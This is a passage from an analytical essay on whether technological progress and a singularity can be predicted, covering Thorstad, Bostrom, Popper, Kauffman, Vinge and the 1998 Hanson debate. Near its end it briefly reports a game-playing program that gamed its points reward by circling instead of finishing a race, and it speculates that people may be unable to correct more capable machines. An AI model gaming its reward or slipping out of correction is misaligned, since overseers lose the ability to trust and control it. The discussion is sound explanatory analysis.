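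In 2005, the American physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure innovation as a whole. He took about 7,200 events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then declined, and he projected that by 2024 it would be as low as in the Dark Ages. He also found that American patents per person peaked in 1915.

Kurzweil objected that the list of events was arbitrary. The futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation takes place inside machines, where historians tend to miss it. Dividing by population also distorts the result. World population grew almost fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so a historian who listed the same number of events for every year would produce a fall of nearly 80 per cent in events per person. A compiler's habits could therefore create the appearance of decline in Huebner's count,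 just as they could create the appearance of acceleration in Modis's milestones.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the evidence on research productivity to argue against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that growth could then accelerate for long enough to produce such a gap.

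The first reason is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. The second is that good ideas run out, with the easiest found first, and using machines to search for them doesn't replenish the supply. The third is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The fourth is that energy, money and the size of atoms limit growth. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

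Thorstad's main opponent is Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) models the growth rate of a machine's intelligence, I, as the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does its own design work, effort rises in proportion to I. With constant recalcitrance, dI/dt is then proportional to I and growth is exponential. Bostrom appealed to Moore's law to suggest that recalcitrance might fall as 1/I, which makes dI/dt proportional to I² and growth hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that chipmakers had to increase their effort eighteenfold to keep up Moore's law, and that intelligence did not double each time the hardware did.

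The rise in research effort weakens Bostrom's model less than it seems to. If transistor numbers doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold. Researchers were therefore adding about three million times as many transistors a year with 18 times the effort, so the effort needed to add one transistor fell by a factor of about 170,000. The effort needed for each doubling did rise, but only in proportion to roughly the fifth root of the number of transistors. If research effort grew as fast as the number of transistors, it would easily outpace that rise, and growth would still be hyperbolic.

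The disagreement is then about how much research ability a machine gains from extra hardware. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If research ability also rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of hardware, the growing difficulty eventually outweighs these gains and progress slows.

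But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favour, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Research ability has no agreed scale, so these results cannot show which side is right.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, answers a related argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essay replies that Naam's calculation holds computing power fixed, but a capable AI could obtain more. It adds that an approximate solution is often enough. Finding the shortest route through a large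 number of cities can be impossibly slow in the worst case, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

These replies make it harder to argue that diminishing returns must stop self-improvement early, but they don't show that it would continue through many orders of magnitude. As Thorstad argues, the burden of proof is on those who claim it would. He allows that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge, so his argument is compatible with machines somewhat more capable than people.

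### One S-curve after another

Allen and Greaves wrote that laws like Kurzweil's work for a time and then stop. Kurzweil replied that they had confused a single method with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking in the 1950s, but as their limits became clear, researchers put more effort into finding a replacement. Even if progress in each method follows an S-curve, a series of such methods can add up to exponential growth.

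Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but objects that periods of slow growth separate them and that the whole series lies within a larger S-curve, which eventually levels off too.

American oil production after 1970 supports both Kurzweil and Modis's first objection. Annual output fell for most of the next four decades, as the S-curve predicted. Then fracking released oil that older methods could not reach, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 record. A new curve did begin, but nearly forty years after the 1970 peak.

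Whether a larger S-curve exists depends on how much each new method improves performance. If every method multiplies performance by ten and takes the same time to do it, the overall trend is exponential. But suppose the first method improves performance a hundredfold, the second tenfold and the third about threefold, with each factor the square root of the one before. The total improvement then stays below 10,000-fold, however many methods follow.

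Shrinking gains or lengthening gaps between methods would therefore count against the stacking reply. Kurzweil's chart of computers showed neither up to 2001, since doubling times became shorter across the five technologies. To test the reply on later data, forecasters would have to choose the measure in advance and say how long a stall must last to count as failure. Otherwise supporters could treat any slowdown as a pause, or switch to a measure that was still improving. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose rapidly until about 2005 and have grown little since, while the amount of computing a dollar buys has kept rising.

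## The view that new inventions cannot be predicted in principle

Kurzweil, Modis and Thorstad disagree about how fast technology will improve, but all three treat the record of past progress as evidence about the future. Some philosophers and scientists think that no record, however good, would let us predict new inventions. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argue that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody can even list the things people might invent.

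### Popper's argument

Popper, an Austrian-British philosopher of science, was arguing against Marxists and others who thought that scientific laws allowed them to predict history. He called their view historicism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, recounts that he had developed the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In his 1957 preface he announced that he had since refuted it on strictly logical grounds. If we write out his reason for the crucial step as a premise, the argument runs:

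1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No predictor, whether a scientist, a computer or a whole society, can know today by scientific means what it will discover only tomorrow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict scientifically how human knowledge will grow.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The short defence of premise 2 is that if we knew tomorrow's discovery today, it would not be tomorrow's discovery. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. It compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor is right about such questions but hasn't shown that the exam contains any. Similarly, Popper hasn't shown that people will ever discover anything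 we don't already know.

The objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument only slightly. He needs one extra premise, that people will go on making unforeseen discoveries, which the essay's author also thinks is likely. Popper's conclusion then rests on experience as well as logic.

Popper didn't regard the short defence as a proof. His longer one concerns a machine used to predict its own results. Suppose a computer will take a year to solve a problem. If it could predict the solution within a month, it would have solved the problem in a month, so it can never predict its own answer before finding it. A faster computer could find the answer first, but Popper applied the argument to whole societies, and a society that contains the faster computer has made the discovery as soon as that computer finishes. The argument doesn't require computational irreducibility, the idea that some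 processes have no shortcut, because a shortcut would only lead to the discovery sooner.

The proof applies to the answer itself, but a predictor can know a good deal about an answer without having it. Suppose nobody had yet found the millionth prime number. The nth prime is roughly n(ln n + ln ln n − 1), so mathematicians could still estimate the millionth at about 15.44 million. The actual number is 15,485,863, so the estimate is within 0.3 per cent. Someone who knew the speed of the computer searching for it could also say roughly when the search would finish.

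### MacIntyre's wheel

The Scottish philosopher MacIntyre spent decades criticizing the human sciences. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces this critique back to the first British New Left. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre developed Popper's point with a story in which someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

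MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because predicting it in full would require already having it. The wheel example supports this well because describing a wheel is a large part of inventing one. With many other inventions, the idea comes long before the working device. Physicists have had the idea of a fusion power station since the middle of the twentieth century, but nobody has yet built one that supplies electricity. A forecast that someone will do so by 2045 may be wrong, but it can be made without first inventing the power station. The same is true of a forecast that someone will build a solar panel that converts half the sunlight falling on it into electricity.

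The Stone Age forecaster could also have predicted that people would find a way for one person to move a load that then took ten. This prediction specifies what the invention would do but not how, so a raft or a tame ox would have fulfilled it as well as a wheel. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build it. The essay doesn't rely on this reply, arguing instead that Popper's argument can be refuted more directly. But this reply is more useful for technological forecasting. A newspaper owner in 1900 who wanted to know about future competitors needed to know that people would watch moving pictures at home, and a prediction could have told them this without explaining how a television works.

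A strong theory can supply still more of the content. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to describe an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and is 5.9 times as dense as water. MacIntyre could rightly reply that a new element was not a radically new concept, but then his argument applies only to discoveries that no existing theory describes.

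### When the content of a discovery matters

Even if nobody can predict the content of discoveries, Popper's last step doesn't follow for every part of history. Mises Wire points out that we might be able to foresee some important developments but not all of them, and that the fall of capitalism could be one we can foresee. A follower of Popper can answer that an unforeseen discovery might save capitalism. We could then rely on the prediction only if capitalism would fall whatever people discover.

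Some forecasts come close to meeting that condition. For example, a different set of innovations might have lowered the price of solar panels just as much. A 1930 forecast of how the next world war would end would have failed the condition badly, because it required knowing about nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in December 1938. Even a perfect forecast of the overall rate of progress in physics would not have helped, because the outcome depended on that particular discovery.

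Popper wrote that his argument ruled out predicting events only so far as the growth of knowledge might influence them, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. The argument therefore has little force against Kurzweil's claim that overall progress is steady, but much more against detailed descriptions of how people will live in 2045.

### The adjacent possible

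Popper's argument leaves room for a forecaster who can't say what people will discover but can list the possibilities and give each a probability. Kauffman denies that anyone can do even this. His argument starts from the adjacent possible, which Kauffman (2004), in *Kauffman's Law*, defined for chemistry as the set of new molecules that can be made from those that exist now, and also applied to technology. In 1700, when nobody had a battery, the telephone was more than one step away from existing technology. By 1876 it was within one step, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted rival designs to the American patent office on the same day.

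So far, the idea of the adjacent possible makes technology look more predictable, since it suggests that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist. In 2004 Kauffman proposed as a law that living things, on average, move into the adjacent possible as fast as they can sustain, though he was very unsure of it. *Biocosmology* (2022) develops the adjacent possible into a quantitative theory that counts physical configurations.

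His later claim is about uses rather than configurations. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) contrasts evolution with physics. A physicist who studies seven billiard balls on a table needs 28 numbers, two for the position of each ball and two for its momentum. The edges of the table limit the positions, so the physicist knows the full set of possible states, called the phase space, before the first shot. If the motion is chaotic, long forecasts fail, but the phase space stays the same.

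Longo and colleagues argue that the phase space itself changes in evolution. Water got into the lungs of some early fish, leaving a sac that held both air and water. The sac evolved into the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. A biologist describing the fish now needs a variable for buoyancy control, which was not previously a function of that organ. The swim bladder also gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. It made a new kind of worm possible without causing one to evolve, a relation they call enablement. They argue that nobody could name every such change of use that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments in which people might live, or know when the list was complete.

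In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, Kauffman (2013) makes the same argument about the economy. In one example, which he says may be only a story, engineers trying to build a tractor mount a heavy engine on one chassis after another, and each chassis breaks. Then one of them notices that the engine block is rigid enough to be the chassis. The other example, from a newspaper report, is about a man in Tokyo with a tiny apartment, 2,000 books and a new baby. He scanned the books into his iPad and sold them, then started a business doing the same for his neighbours for a share of the sales. Apple had not planned for this business, which also depended on Tokyo residents having small apartments and too many books.

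### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, present the argument with a screwdriver. It has four steps:

1. The number of uses is indefinite. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and the owner can rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Nobody could have used one to short an electric circuit in 1265, and nobody knows what uses people will find in the next thousand years.
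2. The uses have no natural order, and we can't deduce one from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't infer from this that its corners will crack coconuts.
3. Therefore no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, find a new one.
4. Without a complete list of possible outcomes, forecasters can't assign probabilities to them or estimate how wrong a forecast might be.

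Step 3 is too strong. A simple program can list every string of up to 100 letters and spaces. There are about 10¹⁴³ of them, so the program would never finish in practice, but the full list includes every use that anyone can describe that briefly. It includes "short an electric circuit", although nobody in 1265 would have understood the phrase. The program has no way to tell which strings describe real uses. Kauffman and Roli come close to this point when they discuss Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Readers there must rely on their own experience to tell a meaningful book from a random one. It is therefore more plausible to claim that uses are hard to recognize than that no program could list them.

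It also doesn't follow that no program can find a new use. Researchers already give language models tasks of this type. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) contains 20 questions in which the usual tool is missing and something else must replace it, such as a saucepan to hammer a nail or a swimming cap to carry water. In *CreativityBench* (2026), researchers instruct a model to write six uses for a part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and to say when each would fail. These are weak counterexamples because the researchers chose the answers to the questions in advance, and the instructions exclude uses too rare to be practical. To refute Kauffman, a program would need to think of something like the Tokyo business before any person did.

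Kauffman and Roli go further and argue that set theory, and therefore nearly all mathematics, doesn't apply to the appearance of new uses. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the claim. The argument is that set theory has an axiom that two sets are equal if they have the same members, and nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But the axiom only defines when sets are equal, and doesn't require that anyone can check. For example, the people who will be alive in 2100 form a set, and demographers estimate its size even though nobody can name most of its members.

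### Probabilities without a complete list

The fourth step matters most to forecasters. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so it seems that a forecaster who doesn't know all the outcomes can't give a probability to any of them. One solution is to add an entry for "something else". For example, a forecaster might think there is a 70 per cent chance that the next big fall in solar prices will come from one of five known methods, and a 30 per cent chance that it will come from something else. The list is then complete, though the last entry covers most of what the forecaster doesn't know.

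Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. In 1953 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a method based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N observations include n₁ kinds that have turned up exactly once, the chance is about n₁/N. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of the species have turned up only once, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is about 5 per cent. The naturalist doesn't need a list of the missing species, but the next butterfly must come from the same population as the others. Inventions may break that condition, because each one changes what people can invent next. The method could therefore give a rough estimate of how often new kinds of invention will appear while conditions stay similar, but it couldn't describe them.

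Kauffman and Roli consider the related objection that scientists often use approximate theories and could do so here. They reply that without a list of possible outcomes, nobody can estimate the error of a theory of evolution, so the theory is not even approximate. This may be true of a forecast of the next invention, but not of a forecast of prices. Whatever engineers invent, the price per watt of solar panels in 2035 will be a positive number, so forecasters know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them.

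New uses can still undermine such a forecast by changing which quantity is worth predicting. A forecaster in 1900 could have given perhaps accurate probabilities for the price of a telegram in 2000, but nobody then had a reason to ask what it would cost to send a photograph from a telephone.

### Is the limit in the world or in us?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting on them, and could calculate the whole future. Kauffman's critics can ask whether such an intellect would have predicted the evolution of the swim bladder. Longo and colleagues claim that no law determines how life evolves, which would make the limit on prediction a fact about the world. But when Kauffman and Roli discuss Laplace, they say they mean that prediction is impossible for humans, which is a much weaker claim.

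One of their own examples supports the weaker version. Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. If every particle in the universe had made one in each smallest unit of time since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 10¹⁴⁰. The universe will never contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible proteins. But this calculation works only because the list of possible proteins is fixed in advance. There may be no such list of their uses, but each use still depends on some arrangement of matter that a physicist could in principle describe.

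Kauffman and Roli reply that physics alone can't explain why hearts exist, because hearts exist to keep animals alive, so on their view causes run from the whole organism down to its parts. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, grants Kauffman's premises for the sake of argument, but objects that Kauffman takes on large philosophical commitments without accounting for them. For example, Kauffman infers that functions are real features of the world from the fact that successful biological theories refer to them, and many empiricist philosophers reject this kind of inference. The objection affects Kauffman's picture of the universe more than his conclusion about forecasting, because if no human can list all the uses of a screwdriver, it makes no practical difference to a forecaster whether Laplace's imaginary intellect could.

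Economists raised similar doubts when Kauffman and several co-authors wrote that innovations are uncaused and that no laws determine how the economy evolves. These critics argued that innovations do have causes and that researchers can find lawlike patterns in them. One critic, Pavel Pelikan, suggested that the causes work partly by chance. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015), in *Economics for a creative world*, answered that even if they do, there are still changes that nobody could have stated in advance, and that they were challenging only certain strong ideas of universal causation. They also accepted that social life has recognizable regularities. Their position on economics is therefore compatible with a steady trend in solar panel prices, as long as nobody claims that a law guarantees it.

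### Guliciuc's complexity fallacy

In a 2018 paper in the journal *Information*, the Romanian philosopher Viorel Guliciuc accuses supporters of singularity forecasts of a "complexity fallacy", treating something complex, and so only partly predictable, as if it were merely complicated. Unlike a watch, for example, a stock market can't be understood by taking it apart.

Kurzweil doesn't obviously make this mistake, because he claims only that the total is regular. Since Guliciuc also thinks that complex systems are partly predictable, he has to show that the total belongs to the unpredictable part. His best evidence is the British physicist Richard Jones's observation that "technology" covers many things moving at different speeds. At any time some technologies are advancing quickly, some are standing still and a few are going backwards.

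Guliciuc's second charge is that seeing accelerating change is a case of apophenia, the habit of seeing meaningful patterns in unrelated things. He thinks Kurzweil and his followers went looking for acceleration and selected the data that showed it. He compares the singularity to a face seen in a cloud, because people expect future machines to resemble humans.

Guliciuc printed several of his reviewers' objections in the paper, with his replies. One reviewer refused to accept that exponential growth was a false pattern in random data. Another commented that critics may call the choice of technologies subjective but can't deny that the chosen technologies have accelerated. Guliciuc asked in reply who decides which technologies to include, and what justifies extending the result to all the others.

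Both sides have a point, and later data can help decide between them. Suppose a coin toss determines whether each of 1,000 technologies improves or worsens each year. The chance that any one of them improves ten years in a row is 1 in 1,024, so someone who searches all 1,000 has a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one "law" of steady progress. In the eleventh year, that technology is as likely to worsen as to improve. A pattern that comes only from selection therefore tends to disappear in later data.

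The amount of computing a dollar buys has passed this test, since it kept rising after Kurzweil published his chart in 2001. The price of solar panels also fell too far and for too long for the decline to be a pattern read into noise. Guliciuc's charge is much stronger against the lists of historical milestones, whose trend failed the same test. It is also a fair objection to extending a trend in computing to technology as a whole. But he supports the charge partly by saying that researchers disagree about whether change is accelerating, and disagreement alone can't show that a pattern is false.

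Guliciuc also argues that today's machines can't handle complexity because they follow "linear" and predictable steps. Besides Allen's complexity brake, he relies on EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules. The players did much better than the best published algorithms, and he concludes that networks of people, unlike networks of computers, can solve problems with missing data.

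The game showed that people beat the algorithms of the time, not that they would beat every possible algorithm. A machine that follows fixed steps can still be unpredictable. For example, repeatedly doubling a number and dropping the whole part is a fixed rule that produces chaos. Modern neural networks also aren't linear in the mathematical sense. Engineers put a nonlinear function between the layers because without it a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Machines can also handle missing data, since engineers train language models by making them predict text they haven't yet seen.

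Guliciuc originally concluded that human-like machine intelligence is impossible. One reviewer suggested a weaker conclusion, that arguments from accelerating change can't establish that it is possible, and he accepted it. This version is compatible with someone building such a machine.

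## The view that prediction stops at machines smarter than people

The limits that Popper and Kauffman describe would have applied to a forecaster in 1265 as much as to one today. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected a limit that sets in at a particular event. In a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, identified the event as the creation of minds greater than ours. If we add a premise that he leaves unstated, the third below, his argument runs:

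1. Technology will soon produce minds greater than ours, through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.
2. These minds will take over the work of invention. Progress will become much faster, and will include the creation of still greater minds in even less time.
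3. Our models of the future come from a history in which people did the inventing.
4. Therefore our models will fail once greater minds drive progress.

Vinge thought science-fiction writers noticed the problem first, because they try to tell specific stories about what technology will do. They increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Such a wall is a prediction horizon, a date or event beyond which forecasts are claimed to carry no information.

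### Speed and incomprehension

Vinge gave two separate reasons to think our models will fail, one of which is speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which must test each variation on living creatures. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations much faster still, so that developments people had thought a million years away might arrive within a century.

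Faster research alone shortens how long a forecast lasts, but not how much progress it covers. Suppose forecasters can see 20 years ahead at the present pace, and machines then make research a thousand times as fast. The forecast runs out after about a week, but it could still describe the right inventions in the right order, and anyone who knew the new pace could correct the dates.

The other argument for this view is that people might be unable to understand such machines. Vinge called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that it was the important case. A sped-up dog's mind might live through a thousand dog years without a single human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind. In the last part of the essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he guessed that such minds would copy and merge parts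 of themselves, change size to suit a problem, and exchange thoughts much faster than people can speak. Our ideas of self and of good and evil assume separate minds that change little, so human forecasters might lack the concepts they need.

Either ground, speed or unfamiliarity, could hold without the other. A million copies of an ordinary engineer, each thinking a thousand times as fast as the original, would still think in familiar ways. A mind very unlike a human one might be slow.

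### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate on Vinge's idea. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, after which Vinge replied and joined a two-week discussion by email. One commenter, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people used the word singularity for at least three different claims:

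- **Verticality:** at some point technology will advance extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone will create minds far more capable than ours.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom thought that the third claim, Unpredictability, could be false even if the other two were true. He objected that it is much stronger than admitting that we know little about the distant future, because it means that no one could have such knowledge. People who believed it would have no reason to try for a good outcome, since they could not tell which of their actions would help.

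This gives us a reason to hope that Unpredictability is false, but no evidence that it is. It does reveal a tension in Vinge's position. He wrote in 1993 that people could still set the initial conditions and make the result less harmful. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) recommended aiming for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years, rather than a "hard" one that might take less than 100 hours. This advice assumes that a slow transition is more likely to end well, which is a prediction about what happens after machines become smarter than people. The prediction can be very weak. Someone who gives a slow transition a 51 per cent chance of ending well, and a sudden one 50 per cent, has a reason to choose the slow one despite knowing almost nothing about the result.

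Complete unpredictability is also hard to put into numbers. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who took part in the debate, suggested that predicting means giving different probabilities to different futures. If we can predict nothing, we should presumably treat all futures as equally likely, but their probabilities then depend on how we list them. If we list only survival and extinction, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Splitting survival into one future where people stay in charge and another where machines rule them raises that chance to 67 per cent.

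Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also commented, was worried that the idea stopped people from thinking. He complained that many discussions ended with the claim that nobody could predict anything after the singularity, much as believers might end one by appealing to the will of God. At that time he distinguished three meanings of the word. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later listed nine:

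| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates minds smarter than people |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
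| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection makes the system unstable and causes a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-curve starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity". Kurzweil's is accelerating change, and Modis's is an inflexion point. Only one, the prediction horizon, is about what forecasters can know. The other eight are events in the world that somebody might in principle predict, so an argument that growth will be explosive doesn't by itself show that it will be unpredictable. Sandberg places Vinge under the prediction horizon but notes that Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings.

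### Doubts about speed

Hanson's own comment questioned whether greater minds would speed up progress as much as Vinge supposed. He described a common picture in which an engineer repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter, working slightly faster each time. If the first improvement takes a week and each one takes 1/1.01 times as long as the one before, infinitely many improvements take 101 weeks. But this assumes the task never gets harder. If each improvement needs 2 per cent more work than the last, each takes about 1 per cent longer, so there is no explosion.

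Hanson gave several examples of tasks that do get harder. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of another year of study eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. Computers had been making chip engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. He also argued that faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not permanently speed up its growth.

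The philosopher Max More added that obstacles outside the machine would slow change. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became apparent. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with change faster than any in history but still continuous.

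Hal Finney, a programmer, defended Vinge in the email discussion. He argued that if computers had millions of times humanity's total brainpower and used it as well as people do, the ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if total computing power determined progress and kept growing at its existing rate, output might double every two years. That would be an extraordinary thousandfold increase in 20 years, but much slower than the transition of a month or two that Vinge had imagined. The two men disagreed about the strength of a feedback loop, which researchers can now begin to measure by studying how much AI speeds up AI research.

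Vinge himself described a future in which the loop fails. Software in general might gain only a fixed amount from each doubling of hardware power, like the chess and weather programs that Thorstad cites. Large software projects would keep failing, and demand for faster hardware would fall behind Moore's law. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, though "not at all a sure thing".

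### Goldfish, butterflies and chess programs

Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. He argued that once a creature has general language and can reason about minds, it can understand the general nature of much more capable minds. Groups can also understand things that no single member does.

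Damien Sullivan, another commenter, thought that no idea need be permanently beyond human understanding, since a person with enough time and memory can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can. But someone who checked one step of an argument every second, for 16 hours a day, would need more than 47 years to check a billion steps, and might still not see why the argument worked. A mind that differed from ours only in speed could therefore be incomprehensible in practice, so Vinge's two grounds are more closely connected than his comparison with dogs suggests.

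Finney argued that prediction doesn't require much understanding. Butterflies don't know what people are, but they avoid large animals, and so escape some of the people who want to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. These insects' simple models of us work for the things they need to predict, and our simple models of superintelligent machines might work too. But a cockroach's model of people leaves out some dangers, such as insecticide. Natural selection also fitted insects' behaviour to larger animals over a very long period, whereas we would be meeting superintelligent machines for the first time.

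The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a more formal argument, a short proof by contradiction, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. Like Popper's argument, this one rules out complete predictions but not partial ones. Yampolskiy accepts that people might do better than chance at guessing a superintelligence's decisions, and that they can often predict the outcome without knowing the steps.

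In chess, a program's results can be much easier to predict than its moves. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, knew it would try to win without knowing which moves it would make. A spectator who can guess a program's next move correctly half the time has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 moves in a row. But if the program is rated 800 points above its opponent, the spectator can expect it to score about 99 points in 100 games.

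Greater intelligence can therefore make the outcome easier to predict, provided the forecaster knows the machine's goal. In chess, the rules specify that goal. Outside games, Yampolskiy warns, people may not know the goal precisely, or may know only something as vague as making the world better.

### A few end states

Bostrom thought that forecasters could work out the goals of a superintelligence from the people who would build it. He called his proposal the track hypothesis:

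1. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values.
2. It will be able to make the world fit those values, and it will not change the most basic of them.
3. For each value there is a state of the world that contains as much of it as possible. If the machine values only pleasure, for example, this is the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure.
4. Only a fairly small number of values are likely, namely those that many influential people hold when they create the machine.
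5. Therefore the world will probably settle into one of a few end states.

Even if this is right, the forecast leaves out a lot. Bostrom admitted that we might know pleasure would prevail without being able to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in it would feel like.

The hypothesis depends on the machine having the values its makers intended. Bostrom acknowledged that it might not, but thought this would require a serious mistake. He wrote that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but that it was hard to see why anyone would build one that did.

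A machine's makers could get something as strange as park benches without wanting it. Engineers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour that seems to match what they want, rather than by writing values into it, and the match may be poor. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. The researchers could see and correct the error, but people might not be able to do that with a machine more capable than they are.

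Many parts of an intended set of values can also go wrong. If the set has 20 independent parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of reaching the machine intact, the chance that all of them do is only 36 per cent. Forecasters would then have to consider the values that influential people hold and every set that training might produce by accident, which could be an extremely long list. By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself was treating the task of giving a machine the intended values as a difficult unsolved problem.

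Two other commenters doubted the second step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, expected superintelligent minds to work out what was truly good, whatever their makers had wanted. Sandberg doubted that one machine or its owner would dominate everyone else. He thought other groups would be close behind with their own prototypes, and noted that the United States had been unable to turn its lead in nuclear weapons into control of the world. If several machines with different values had to bargain, the world might settle into a compromise not on Bostrom's list.

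One of Bostrom's predictions depends less on knowing a superintelligence's values. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. More matter and energy would help with almost any open-ended goal, such as producing pleasure or making park benches. But a machine built only to look after one forest might not expand, so even this prediction requires some knowledge of the machine's goals.

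### Vinge's reply

In answering his critics, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he had come to find a milder view more plausible. A superhuman mind might, for example, have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, supported by an enormous amount of unconscious processing, and so resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. In his 2005 talk, Vinge again said only that the period after superhuman intelligence arrived would be less predictable than what came before.

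Hanson replied that this left the most controversial part, the timing, undefended. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine over a billion years. Vinge expected such a change within a few years of the first superhuman machines and, in Hanson's view, supported this with little more than an analogy to evolution.

If the future only becomes less predictable, there is no point at which prediction stops altogether. Hanson preferred the image of a fog to that of a wall, since in a fog some things remain visible further away than others. The laws of physics should be among the last to disappear, because they apply to machines of any intelligence, and Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability had already made an exception for them.

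### Designs without dates

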